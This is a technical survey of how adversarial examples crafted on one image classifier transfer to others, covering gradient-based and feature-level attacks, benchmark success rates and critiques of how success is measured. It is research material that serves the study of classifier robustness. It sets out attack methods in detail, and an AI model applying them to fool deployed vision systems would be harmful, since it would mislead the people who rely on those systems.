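# Transfer of adversarial examples across image-classifier architectures and through diffusion purification

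## What it means for an adversarial example to transfer, and how success is counted

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that an image classifier mislabels it. The classifier labelled the original correctly, and a person still sees the same dog or lorry in the altered version. The usual way to find such a change is to work backwards through the classifier's computations, which requires a full copy of it. But some adversarial examples transfer, which means that an image computed on one model also fools other models with different designs and separate training. Keeping a model private is therefore not a good defence, because an attacker may be able to fool it without ever having had access to it.

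In the 2013 paper that drew neural network researchers' attention to adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues reported that images computed against one network often fooled networks with a different structure or different training data. A few years later, Papernot and colleagues turned this observation into a practical attack. They trained a stand-in model, computed adversarial examples on it, and used those against remote classifiers whose internals they could not inspect. The stand-in is now generally called the surrogate model, and the model under attack is called the target model.

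### Classifiers, layers and features

An image classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$ and returns one score for each category. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the category with the highest probability is the predicted label. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel. Most research on transfer uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and classifiers that sort them into 1,000 categories.

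The loss, written $\mathcal{L}(f(x), y)$, measures how badly the model does on an image whose correct label is $y$. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss while keeping the images fixed, whereas an attack adjusts the image to raise the loss while keeping the weights fixed. Both use the gradient, which gives how fast the loss changes as each weight or pixel value increases.

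An image classifier computes class scores from an image through a series of layers, often dozens, each of which transforms the output of the one before. The activations of the middle layers are the network's intermediate features. Some respond to edges or textures, and deeper ones respond to parts of objects. A feature-level attack defines its objective on these activations, not only on the final class scores.

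A convolutional network (CNN) builds its features by sliding small filters, often three pixels by three, across the image. Each filter responds to the same local pattern wherever it occurs. Because the filters are small, early layers combine only neighbouring pixels, and a feature depends on the whole image only after many layers. The usual surrogate model in this field is ResNet-50, a CNN with 50 layers and shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past the next few layers.

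A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. The original design divides a 224-pixel image into 196 patches, each 16 pixels square. Its layers then use attention, which computes a weight for each pair of patches and replaces each patch's vector with a weighted mixture of all the others. Opposite corners of the image can therefore influence each other from the first layer. Later designs such as Swin restrict attention to local windows, which restores some of the CNN's emphasis on nearby parts of the image.

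### The budget, and how an attack spends it

The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, is the most that any single pixel value may change. Without this limit, an attacker could replace the image with a different photograph. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so papers write the budget as a fraction of 255. At $\varepsilon = 16/255$, a value of 120 may become anything from 104 to 136, and the same limit applies to each of the image's 150,528 values.

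The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, spends the whole budget in one step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x), y)\right)$$

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the full $\varepsilon$ in that direction. If the loss were linear in the image, this step would increase it as much as possible, since each value contributes most when it moves as far as the limit allows. The loss would rise by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which explains how changes too small to matter individually can add up to a wrong label.

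Real losses curve, and a direction that is right at the starting image may be wrong a short distance away. Iterative FGSM (I-FGSM) therefore takes $T$ small steps of size $\alpha$ and computes a fresh gradient at each:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\left\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x_t), y)\right)\right\}$$

Here $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips each pixel value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same procedure started from a random point inside the budget, sometimes with several restarts. Papers on transfer use the two names almost interchangeably.

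The momentum version, MI-FGSM, adds a memory of earlier gradients:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x_t), y)}{\lVert \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x_t), y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\left\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})\right\}$$

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values puts all gradients on one scale, and the decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the running total carries over to the next step. Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel value, in arbitrary units, is +3 at the first step and −1 at each of the next two. I-FGSM moves the value up, then down twice. With $\mu = 1$ the running total is 3, then 2, then 1, so MI-FGSM moves the value up all three times. Momentum damps such reversals, many of which are specific to the surrogate model.

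### What the attacker can reach

Attacks differ in how much access to the target model they assume. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model itself, including its weights and gradients. All three methods above are white-box attacks when the attacker tests the image on the model used to make it. In a query attack, the attacker needs only the target model's outputs, either scores or just the label, and improves the image by trial and error. This requires many requests, which takes time and may attract notice. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the image by running a white-box attack on the surrogate model, without querying the target model, and then submits it to the target model.

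An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label chosen in advance, so the attacker lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one. "Targeted" refers to the chosen label, not to the target model, which both kinds of attack have. Targeted attacks transfer far less often, and nearly all the headline figures for transfer are for untargeted attacks.

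### The attack success rate and the usual protocol

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of adversarial images that the tested model labels wrongly. For a set $\mathcal{A}$ of adversarial images,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{x_i^{adv} \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\left(f(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\right)$$

where $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when the label is wrong and 0 when it is right. The targeted version counts only the images that receive the chosen label.

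An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the test conditions, which for years varied from paper to paper. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) collected more than a hundred transfer attacks and ran them under one set of conditions, based on what had become common practice. They use 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images, resized to 224 by 224 pixels, and let each pixel value change by at most 16/255. Untargeted attacks take ten steps of 1.6/255, so a pixel value that moves in the same direction every time just reaches the limit. Targeted attacks take 300 steps. The surrogate model is ResNet-50 unless an attack needs another. The other models are three more CNNs, four transformers and five defences, including an adversarially trained model and DiffPure, which cleans the image with a diffusion model before classifying it.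 Attacks that change the objective, including feature-level attacks, normally run on top of MI-FGSM.

Under these conditions the three basic methods give the following success rates, in per cent:

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 (CNN) | Inception-v3 (CNN) | ViT | Swin (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
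| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |

An attack's white-box strength is a poor guide to how well it transfers. I-FGSM fools the surrogate, ResNet-50, almost every time but transfers worse than single-step FGSM. Its ten steps fit the perturbation to peculiarities of ResNet-50 that other models do not share, which Wang, Ge and colleagues describe as overfitting. Adding momentum raises transfer slightly above that of single-step FGSM.

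The benchmark's average column includes the surrogate, so it can overstate transfer. I-FGSM's printed average of 27.7% falls to 21.7% over the twelve models that the attack did not use. The choice of model weights and the way images are stored also affect results, though less. The current ResNet weights in torchvision, a widely used software library, were trained with stronger data augmentation and resist attacks better than the old ones. Some studies test images held in memory at fractional pixel values, but a real attacker has to save a file, which rounds the values. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend using the newer weights and testing on saved images.

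### When ordinary mistakes count as successes

ASR counts every image that the model mislabels after the attack as a success, including those it mislabelled before the attack, so it overstates the attack's effect. The overstatement is small when the model is accurate and the images are easy, but these existing errors may account for most of the ASR of an adversarially trained model.

Adversarial training replaces the usual goal of a low loss on the training images with a low loss on the worst perturbed versions of them:

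$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\left(f_\theta(x_i + \delta), y_i\right)$$

An attack approximates the inner maximum, and an ordinary training step then updates the model's weights $\theta$. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that one FGSM step from a random starting point is enough for the approximation, where earlier work had used many PGD steps. Their ImageNet classifier took 12 hours to train and labelled 43% of images correctly under white-box PGD at a budget of 2/255. The 2026 benchmark cites this work for its adversarially trained model. Models trained this way usually make more mistakes on unaltered photographs than ordinary ones do.

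I-FGSM scores 39.7% on this model in the benchmark, compared with 36.5% on VGG-16, which has no defence, and 7.5% on ViT. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that training a model to resist attacks made it easier to fool. BFA, a much stronger feature-level attack, scores 44.6% on this model, 94.1% on VGG-16 and 52.7% on ViT. Its lead over I-FGSM is about 5 percentage points on this model, compared with about 58 on VGG-16 and 45 on ViT.

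Ordinary error would explain both oddities. The model's accuracy on the same 1,000 images before any attack would test this directly, but Wang, Ge and colleagues don't report it. The attack scores give a rough upper limit. The lowest score for any untargeted attack on this model is 38.4%, so ordinary error cannot be much higher unless that attack corrected many wrong labels. Weak attacks also score just above this level (39.7% for I-FGSM, 40.0% for FGSM and 40.6% for MI-FGSM). This pattern would appear if the model got a large block of images wrong regardless of the attack, but the scores alone cannot rule out a block of fragile images that the model gets wrong after almost any disturbance of this size.

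A little algebra shows how much hangs on the answer. Let $c$ be the share of images that the model mislabels before the attack, and $s$ the share of the remaining images that the attack fools. If images that were wrong stay wrong, then

$$\mathrm{ASR} = c + (1 - c)\,s \qquad\text{and so}\qquad s = \frac{\mathrm{ASR} - c}{1 - c}$$

| Assumed ordinary error $c$ | Images I-FGSM really fools ($s$) | Images BFA really fools ($s$) |
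|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.7% | 44.6% |
| 20% | 24.6% | 30.8% |
| 30% | 13.9% | 20.9% |
| 38.4% | 2.1% | 10.1% |

If ordinary error is near the ceiling, as the bunching suggests, I-FGSM has almost no effect on this model, and BFA fools it on about one in ten of the images the model would otherwise classify correctly. The raw figures would then make both attacks look much stronger than they are, and make BFA look only slightly better than I-FGSM when it is nearly five times as effective. Adversarial examples can still transfer to this model. The strongest attack on it in the benchmark, which first fine-tunes the surrogate, scores 70.8%, far too much for ordinary error to account for.

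Choosing a clean-correct subset before the attack avoids this problem. The subset contains only test images that every model under comparison labels correctly in unaltered form, so $c$ is zero for every model and ASR equals $s$. An earlier description of *TransferAttack*, the code library behind the benchmark, reports a set that partly meets this condition, with 1,000 ImageNet images that the adopted models label correctly, apart from exceptions for some categories. The selection only removes clean errors for the models used to make it, so an adversarially trained model can still mislabel unaltered images in a set chosen with undefended classifiers.

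Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, apply the rule in full by using 500 images that every surrogate and target system classifies correctly. Adversarial examples made on an undefended ResNet-50 fool an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on two images (0.4%) with PGD and eight (1.6%) with BFA. These figures are not direct corrections of the benchmark's 39.7% and 44.6%, because the budget is 4/255 instead of 16/255 and the robust model comes from other work. Even with full (white-box) access to the robust model, PGD at this budget fools it on only 32.2% of the images. Wang, Zheng and colleagues therefore also report transfer success as a fraction of white-box success on the target, so that a low score on a target that is hard to fool is not mistaken for poor transfer. For PGD here, the fraction is about 1%.

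Images that every model labels correctly are easier than the rest, and their labels are probably harder to change, so clean-correct ASR may understate how often an attack would succeed on a random photograph. The filtered subset also changes whenever someone adds a model to the comparison, particularly a weak one, so two papers can both filter this way and still measure ASR on different images. Reporting each model's accuracy on the unaltered images next to its ASR would add one row to a table and let readers correct for the filtering themselves.

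## Attacks that push a layer's features away from their original values

I-FGSM fools its surrogate, ResNet-50, on 99.6% of images but a ViT on only 7.5%. From 2018 onwards, several groups tried to narrow this gap by maximising the change in the surrogate's intermediate features, either instead of the classification loss or alongside it.

### Disruption and classification loss

Let $F_l(x)$ be the activations of layer $l$, laid out as one long vector. An attack shifts this vector by $F_l(x^{adv}) - F_l(x)$, and feature disruption is the length of the shift relative to the length of the original vector:

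$$D_l = \frac{\lVert F_l(x^{adv}) - F_l(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert F_l(x)\rVert_2}$$

A value of 0 means the layer's features have not changed, and a value of 1 means the shift is as long as the original feature vector. The formula does not use the label or the class scores, which are the only inputs to the classification loss.

Disruption can be large even when the loss does not change. Suppose a network's last layer has two features, the scores for "dog" and "lorry", and a photograph of a dog has features (6, 5). The shift (−1, 1) gives (5, 6), which changes the label with a disruption of 0.18. The shift (5, 5) gives (11, 10), a disruption of 0.91, but "dog" still leads by one point and the loss is unchanged. An attack on the loss finds the first kind of shift, while an attack on disruption finds long shifts and relies on a long shift in a middle layer upsetting the calculations that follow.

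This helps explain why I-FGSM overfits to its surrogate. Its gradients pass through all of ResNet-50's layers, including the last few, which turn features into scores in a way specific to that network. A ViT computes its scores differently, and I-FGSM's objective doesn't require the perturbation to alter anything the two models share.

Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, examined attacked networks using feature inversion, which searches for an image whose features match given activations. For VGG-16, the image recovered from the features of a PGD-attacked photograph closely resembled the one recovered from the original's features, even though the network had changed its label. However, the features just before the class scores did change. On ResNet-152, with a budget of 8/255, ordinary PGD rotated that feature vector by about 59 degrees on average, and their own attack rotated it by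 about 79. On Inception-v3, the two attacks rotated it by similar amounts. Attacks on the loss therefore leave much of the original image in the features, but how much depends on the layer and the network.

### Disrupting many layers at once

Zhou, Hou and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, kept the classification loss and added two terms. Their 2018 attack, TAP, maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x^{adv}), y) + \lambda \sum_l \lVert T(F_l(x^{adv})) - T(F_l(x))\rVert_2 + \eta \sum_i \left|(w * \delta)_i\right|$$

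where $\delta = x^{adv} - x$ is the perturbation. The sum over $l$ adds up the shifts at all layers. The function $T$ takes the square root of each activation's size and keeps its sign, which stops a few large activations from dominating. Activations of 1 and 0.04 differ by a factor of 25 before this step and by a factor of 5 after it.

The sum over $i$ favours smooth perturbations. The filter $w$ replaces each pixel's perturbation with the average over a three-by-three neighbourhood. If the perturbation alternates between +16 and −16 in a chessboard pattern, the average has a magnitude below 2, but a uniform patch of +16 keeps its full value. Zhou and colleagues reasoned that a network's own filters also average neighbouring pixels, so fine-grained patterns fade as they pass through the layers.

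The TAP paper tested the attack on 1,000 images with a maximum perturbation of 16/255. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate model, the attack success rate on Inception-v4 was 32.3% for I-FGSM, 52.7% for MI-FGSM and 77.9% for TAP. These rates are 100% minus the accuracy reported in the paper. When the terms were removed one at a time, the feature term accounted for most of the gain on ordinary CNNs, while the smoothness term mattered more on adversarially trained models.

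Zhou and colleagues attribute the feature term's success to vanishing gradients, where the loss gradient shrinks as it passes back through a deep network. This cannot be the whole explanation, because each step uses only the gradient's sign, which uniform shrinking doesn't change. The explanation does fit one result with VGG-16, which has fewer layers and much larger gradients. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, TAP did slightly worse than I-FGSM against Inception-v4 (71.9% versus 75.5%).

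The Feature Disruptive Attack of Ganeshan and colleagues drops the classification loss altogether. A feature map has many channels, one for each filter, and at each position the attack compares every channel's original activation with the average across channels. It treats activations above the average as support for the current label and pushes them down, while pushing the others up. At each layer it maximises

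$$\log \lVert F_l^{\,\text{below}}(x^{adv})\rVert_2 - \log \lVert F_l^{\,\text{above}}(x^{adv})\rVert_2$$

and it adds these terms up across the network. If four channels start at 9, 5, 1 and 1, the average is 4, so the attack lowers the first two and raises the last two. A high activation does not necessarily support the label, and Ganeshan and colleagues call the rule only a usable approximation. FIA and later attacks replace it with computed feature weights. Their main comparisons are also white-box, so they are better evidence about disruption than about transfer.

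### Disrupting one layer

Dispersion reduction needs neither a label nor the original features. The attacker picks a layer and lowers the standard deviation of its activations step by step. *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019) notes that the standard deviation is lowest when every element of the feature map has the same value. Such a map has no edges or textures for later layers to build on. The attack was meant to fool models that perform other tasks, such as object detectors, for which a classification loss may not exist. *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019) adds an argument that flattening a layer lowers any later activation that is large for natural images, whether or not it is a class score.

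Neither a flat map nor a long shift points towards any particular class. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, supplied a direction by training small auxiliary networks on the surrogate's features. Each one estimates $p(c \mid F_l(x))$, the probability that the features at layer $l$ come from an image of class $c$. The best version of their targeted attack maximises

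$$p(c_{\text{target}} \mid F_l(x^{adv})) + \eta\, D_l$$

so it moves the features towards the chosen class and away from where they started. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, another CNN, at 16/255, a momentum attack on the classification loss produced the chosen label on 2.9% of images. The auxiliary networks alone raised this to 12.6%, and adding the disruption term raised it to 24.3%.

The direction of the push mattered less for untargeted attacks. Inkawhich and colleagues compared three objectives: lowering the probability of the correct class at one layer, increasing the disruption of that layer's features, and combining the two. The combination generally worked best. At 8/255 and using the best layer, it fooled VGG-19 on 79% of images, averaged over two surrogate models, 27 percentage points more than the best attack on the loss. Lowering the class probability alone often did worse than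 the momentum attack. Disruption alone was second overall and narrowly the best of the three with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate. The tests covered ten ImageNet classes and used only images that both models had labelled correctly.

In a second paper, *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) applied the same objective to several layers together. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the target, both trained on the same 1,000 categories, using five layers instead of one raised targeted success from 19.4% to 38.6%, and adding the classification loss back raised it to 57.9%. When the target was a DenseNet-121 that sorted images into 15 broader categories, adding the classification loss reduced targeted success from 45.5% to 36.3%, so features transferred between the two tasks better than the surrogate's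 decisions did.

### The Intermediate Level Attack

Training auxiliary networks for every class takes a lot of computation. In *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2018) instead use an adversarial example the attacker already has to choose the direction in which to push the features. Their Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) starts with an image $x'$ made by an ordinary attack such as I-FGSM. At the chosen layer, $x'$ shifts the features by $\Delta' = F_l(x') - F_l(x)$. ILA then looks for a new image $x''$, within the same pixel budget, whose shift $\Delta'' = F_l(x'') - F_l(x)$ is longer than $\Delta'$ but points in roughly the same direction.

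The reasoning is that I-FGSM's direction, though not ideal for transfer, is much better than a random one. In pixel space, the attacker can't move much further in that direction because the budget caps the change to each pixel. The features have no such cap, and two images equally close to the original in pixels can be very different distances from it at a middle layer.

Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, reduced the objective to a dot product, which they call the projection loss:

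$$\max_{x''}\; \Delta'' \cdot \Delta'$$

The dot product equals the length of the guide times the distance that the new shift covers in the guide's direction. Take a layer with two features and a guide of (4, 3), which has length 5, and compare two candidate shifts:

| Candidate shift | Length | Angle to the guide | Distance along the guide | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4.8, 3.6) | 6 | 0° | 6 | 4 × 4.8 + 3 × 3.6 = 30 |
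| (10, 0) | 10 | 37° | 8 | 4 × 10 + 3 × 0 = 40 |

The projection loss ranks (10, 0) higher because this shift, although 37 degrees off the guide, is long enough to go further in the guide's direction than the perfectly aligned shift. Length alone is not enough. The shift (−6, 8) also has length 10, but its dot product with the guide is zero because the two are at right angles.

The 2018 version scores length and direction separately, as $\alpha \lVert\Delta''\rVert_2 / \lVert\Delta'\rVert_2$ plus the cosine of the angle between the shifts. The choice of $\alpha$ can change which shift scores higher. At $\alpha = 3$, the value used with I-FGSM, the right-angled shift (−6, 8) scores 6.0 and the aligned shift (4.8, 3.6) scores 4.6. At $\alpha = 0.5$, they score 1.0 and 1.6. Tuning $\alpha$ for each model gained only about one percentage point over the projection loss in the 2019 tests.

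### Choosing the layer

The choice of layer matters far more. Huang and colleagues ran the 2018 attack at every stage of four CNNs trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. The budget was about 3.8/255, and all 10,000 test images were included. To keep the comparison fair, they gave I-FGSM 20 steps and ILA ten steps on top of ten steps of I-FGSM. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate model, the success rates, again converted from accuracy, were as follows (in per cent):

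| Layer attacked in ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 (surrogate) | SENet-18 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 87.7 | 65.3 | 63.1 | 55.5 |
| Normalisation after it | 87.4 | 63.5 | 61.5 | 54.0 |
| Stage 1 | 84.6 | 57.4 | 56.2 | 48.9 |
| Stage 2 | 87.3 | 65.3 | 65.0 | 56.2 |
| Stage 3 | 92.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 63.9 |
| Stage 4 | 94.5 | 57.6 | 56.8 | 43.0 |
| Class scores | 94.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 42.0 |
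| I-FGSM, no ILA | 96.7 | 55.6 | 54.2 | 41.4 |

About five points in each column are errors the models would make without an attack. Attacking stage 3 works best against all three unseen models, by a wide margin, while attacking stage 4 has almost no advantage over I-FGSM. On the surrogate, I-FGSM works better than attacking any layer.

An attacker can't make this table for a model they have never seen, so Huang and colleagues proposed a way to choose the layer using only the surrogate. The attacker runs ILA at each layer in turn and, each time, divides the length of the new shift by the length of the guide at every layer of the network. This ratio usually peaks at the layer under attack, and the attacker picks the latest layer that still shows a peak. The rule selects stage 3 for ResNet-18, and for the other surrogates it selects the best layer or one within about two percentage points of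 it.

The success rate can change sharply between neighboring layers instead of rising smoothly to a single peak in the middle. With GoogLeNet as the surrogate and ResNet-18 as the target, ILA scored 41.7% at one early block, 65.7% at the pooling layer just after it, 64.8% at the layer that the rule picks, and 41.8% one block later. I-FGSM alone scored 44.1%, so ILA can lower the success rate when the layer is poorly chosen.

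There are several explanations for why middle layers usually work best. The 2018 paper suggests that networks learn similar simple features and diverge only at more abstract ones, so the best layer is the last one before they diverge. In 2019, Huang and colleagues identified two effects that favour later layers. I-FGSM's shift lines up better there with a direction that fools many models, and the remaining calculation is closer to linear, so pushing along a straight line works better. However, the last few layers are so nearly linear that a straight push fits the surrogate's own decision boundary much better than the boundary that different models share.

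They tested parts of this account. When they replaced the I-FGSM guide with a perturbation that fools all four models, ILA improved a lot at early layers and very little at late ones, as expected if poor guidance limits ILA at early layers. They also added three linear layers near the end of ResNet-18. ILA's success declined more slowly across these layers when nonlinear functions separated them, which supports the idea that excessive linearity causes the decline. Both experiments used small CNNs on CIFAR-10.

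The auxiliary networks of Inkawhich and colleagues support the same conclusion on ImageNet. Their predictions have little to do with the surrogate's final output at early layers and follow it closely at late layers. Attacks transfer best from the layer just before this agreement begins to rise sharply, where the features already separate the classes but are not yet tied to one network's way of scoring them. The best layer for a given surrogate was the same whichever model was the target, so an attacker can find it by testing against any second model they own, as Inkawhich and colleagues did to choose their combinations of layers.

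The studies agree fairly well on which layers to attack. ILA did best at the end of stage 3 of 4 in ResNet-18 and just after the third of four dense blocks in DenseNet-121. Inkawhich and colleagues' attack did best at the end of the third dense block in DenseNet-121 and near the end of stage 3 in ResNet-50. Dispersion reduction did best somewhat earlier, at the end of stage 2 of 4 in ResNet-152. However, all of these searches used CNNs as surrogates, and none establishes which CNN layer works best against a ViT.

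### Better guides for the shift

ILA takes its direction from the last image that the first attack produced, which may be a poor choice. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, found that ILA worked better with a guide from ten steps of I-FGSM than with one from 100, because the longer run fits the surrogate too closely. Their own method uses the whole run. At each step $t$ they record the feature shift $h_t - h_0$ and the classification loss $\ell_t$, and then they fit a linear map from shifts to loss:

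$$\min_w \sum_t \left(w \cdot (h_t - h_0) - \ell_t\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The vector $w$ gives the direction in feature space along which the loss appears to rise fastest, and the attack maximises the new shift's dot product with it. The penalty $\lambda$ keeps $w$ from overfitting to a few steps. Li and colleagues found that a very large $\lambda$ worked almost as well as the best value, and in that limit $w$ points along the sum of the recorded shifts, each weighted by its loss. With only one recorded shift, the method is the same as ILA.

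They compared the methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that the target models had labelled correctly, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ten other CNNs as targets. The average success rates were:

| Budget | I-FGSM | ILA | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (about 7.7/255) | 25.3% | 56.5% | 60.4% |
| 0.05 (about 12.8/255) | 41.1% | 79.7% | 81.6% |
| 0.1 (25.5/255) | 55.3% | 94.9% | 95.1% |

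Most of the gain comes from ILA itself. The better guide adds four points at the smallest budget and almost nothing at the largest. Starting from a stronger attack did not always help. MI-FGSM alone transferred better than I-FGSM (34.9% against 25.3%), but was a slightly worse guide for ILA (54.4% against 56.5%).

*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) traces a remaining weakness to the two-stage design. While the second stage lengthens the shift, the shift drifts away from the guide, as (10, 0) did in the example above, and this drift makes the attack much less effective. The proposed attack, ILPD, has a single stage. Whenever it computes a gradient, it first shrinks the current shift at the chosen layer by mixing in the original features:

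$$\tilde{h} = h_0 + \gamma\,(h - h_0), \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

The later layers then compute the classification loss from $\tilde{h}$ instead of $h$. For example, if the current shift is (8, 6) and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the loss and its gradient are computed for a shift of (4, 3). The attack therefore searches for changes that would raise the loss even if the shift were half as large. The smaller shift serves as the guide, and the actual shift cannot drift from the guide's direction because it is always the guide multiplied by a positive number, in this case two.

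### How these attacks fare in the 2026 benchmark

Nearly all these attacks beat the alternatives by large margins in their original papers, but the results were much more mixed when Wang and colleagues ran several of them under the benchmark's standard conditions. DIM, included here for comparison, is a much simpler change to MI-FGSM that randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient.

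| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| DIM | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% |
| ILA | 68.7% | 33.4% | 12.8% |
| Li and colleagues | 63.6% | 21.7% | 8.3% |
| ILPD | 87.4% | 72.2% | 44.6% |

ILA does better than MI-FGSM on VGG-16 but worse on Inception-v3 and ViT, and it does worse than DIM on all three. Its successor does worse than ILA, the reverse of what Li and colleagues reported, and on ViT it barely improves on plain I-FGSM.

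The benchmark's Inception-v3 figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Li and colleagues measured 34.9% for ILA and 39.4% for their own method on Inception-v3 with less than half the benchmark's budget, counting only images that the model had originally labelled correctly. One likely cause is that they ran both methods for 100 steps, until the results levelled off, while the benchmark's standard for untargeted attacks is ten. Different model weights or a different choice of layer could also matter. ILA's success varied sharply between neighbouring layers on CIFAR-10, so a poor choice of layer could greatly reduce it. The benchmark does not separate these causes, so its low scores show how the two methods perform at those settings and may understate how well they could work for a careful attacker.

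TAP scores above 93% on VGG-16 but only 15.2% on ViT, less than one point above MI-FGSM. Large shifts at every layer of a CNN apparently transfer much more easily to a similar CNN than to a transformer. ILPD is the exception among these methods, reaching 44.6% on ViT. It also enlarges the shift at a single layer, but recomputes the direction from the classification loss at every step instead of fixing it in advance.

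## Attacks that weight features by their importance

An attack that only increases the size of the shift in a layer's features treats all features alike, although they differ greatly in how they affect the label. Suppose a layer has three features, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the score for "dog" is $3a - 2b$. Lowering $a$ by 4, raising $a$ by 4 and raising $c$ by 4 are shifts of equal size, but the first lowers the dog score by 12, the second raises it by 12, and the third doesn't change it. Treating these shifts alike wastes the attack's perturbation budget, because most pixels influence many features at once, and a pixel value raised to increase $c$ can't also be lowered to reduce $a$.

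Each activation has a feature weight, which estimates how much the activation supports the correct class. An attack can use these weights to push down features with large positive weights, push up those with large negative weights, and mostly ignore the rest.

The obvious weight is the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to the activation, which here would be 3, −2 and 0. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, argued that this raw gradient works poorly as a weight for transferable attacks. In VGG-16 they found it noisy, with large values away from the object. They attributed the noise to features that the surrogate model uses and other models do not, and designed the Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) to average those features out.

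### How FIA works

FIA first makes $N$ copies of the original image and sets a random share $p_d$ of the values in each copy to zero. For each copy, it computes the gradient of the correct class's score $z_y$ (the score before conversion to a probability) with respect to the activations of layer $l$. The feature weights are the sum of these gradients, rescaled to length 1:

$$w = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial z_y(x \odot M_n)}{\partial F_l(x \odot M_n)}$$

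Here $M_n$ is a random mask of zeros and ones, $\odot$ multiplies image and mask entry by entry, and $C$ is the length of the sum. Masking destroys fine detail but leaves the object's shape and general texture, so a feature that responds to the object should support the class in nearly every masked copy, and its gradients add up. The gradients of a feature that depends on accidental detail should vary from copy to copy and largely cancel.

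The attack then looks for an image within the perturbation budget that minimises the weighted sum of the features:

$$\min_{x^{adv}} \; \sum_j w_j \left[F_l(x^{adv})\right]_j$$

FIA minimises the sum using MI-FGSM, with the sign of each step reversed so that it decreases the sum. The weights come from the original image and stay fixed during the attack. Wang and colleagues used 30 masked copies and ten attack steps, so FIA needs about four times as many passes through the surrogate as plain MI-FGSM.

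### A worked example

Suppose the surrogate has two features that support "dog". The target model also relies on the first, which responds to the shape of the ears, but the second is private to the surrogate. The gradients of the surrogate's dog score might look like this:

| Image | Shared feature | Private feature |
|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | 2 | 3 |
| Masked copy 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Masked copy 2 | 3 | −2 |
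| Masked copy 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Masked copy 4 | 2 | −1 |
| Sum of the masked copies | 8 | 1 |

The sum (8, 1) has length 8.06, and dividing by it gives FIA weights of 0.99 and 0.12. The private feature looked more important than the shared one on the unmasked image, but after averaging it has about an eighth of the shared feature's weight.

Suppose both features start at 10 and a group of pixels affects both. Raising these pixels by the full budget lowers the shared feature by 4 and raises the private one by 4, and lowering them does the opposite. The target's dog score is twice the shared feature, so it starts at 20. The target's next-best class scores 15.

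| Attack | Objective if the pixels go up | Objective if the pixels go down | Choice | Target's dog score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient | 2 × (−4) + 3 × 4 = +4 | −4 | Down | 28 |
| FIA | 0.99 × (−4) + 0.12 × 4 = −3.5 | +3.5 | Up | 12 |

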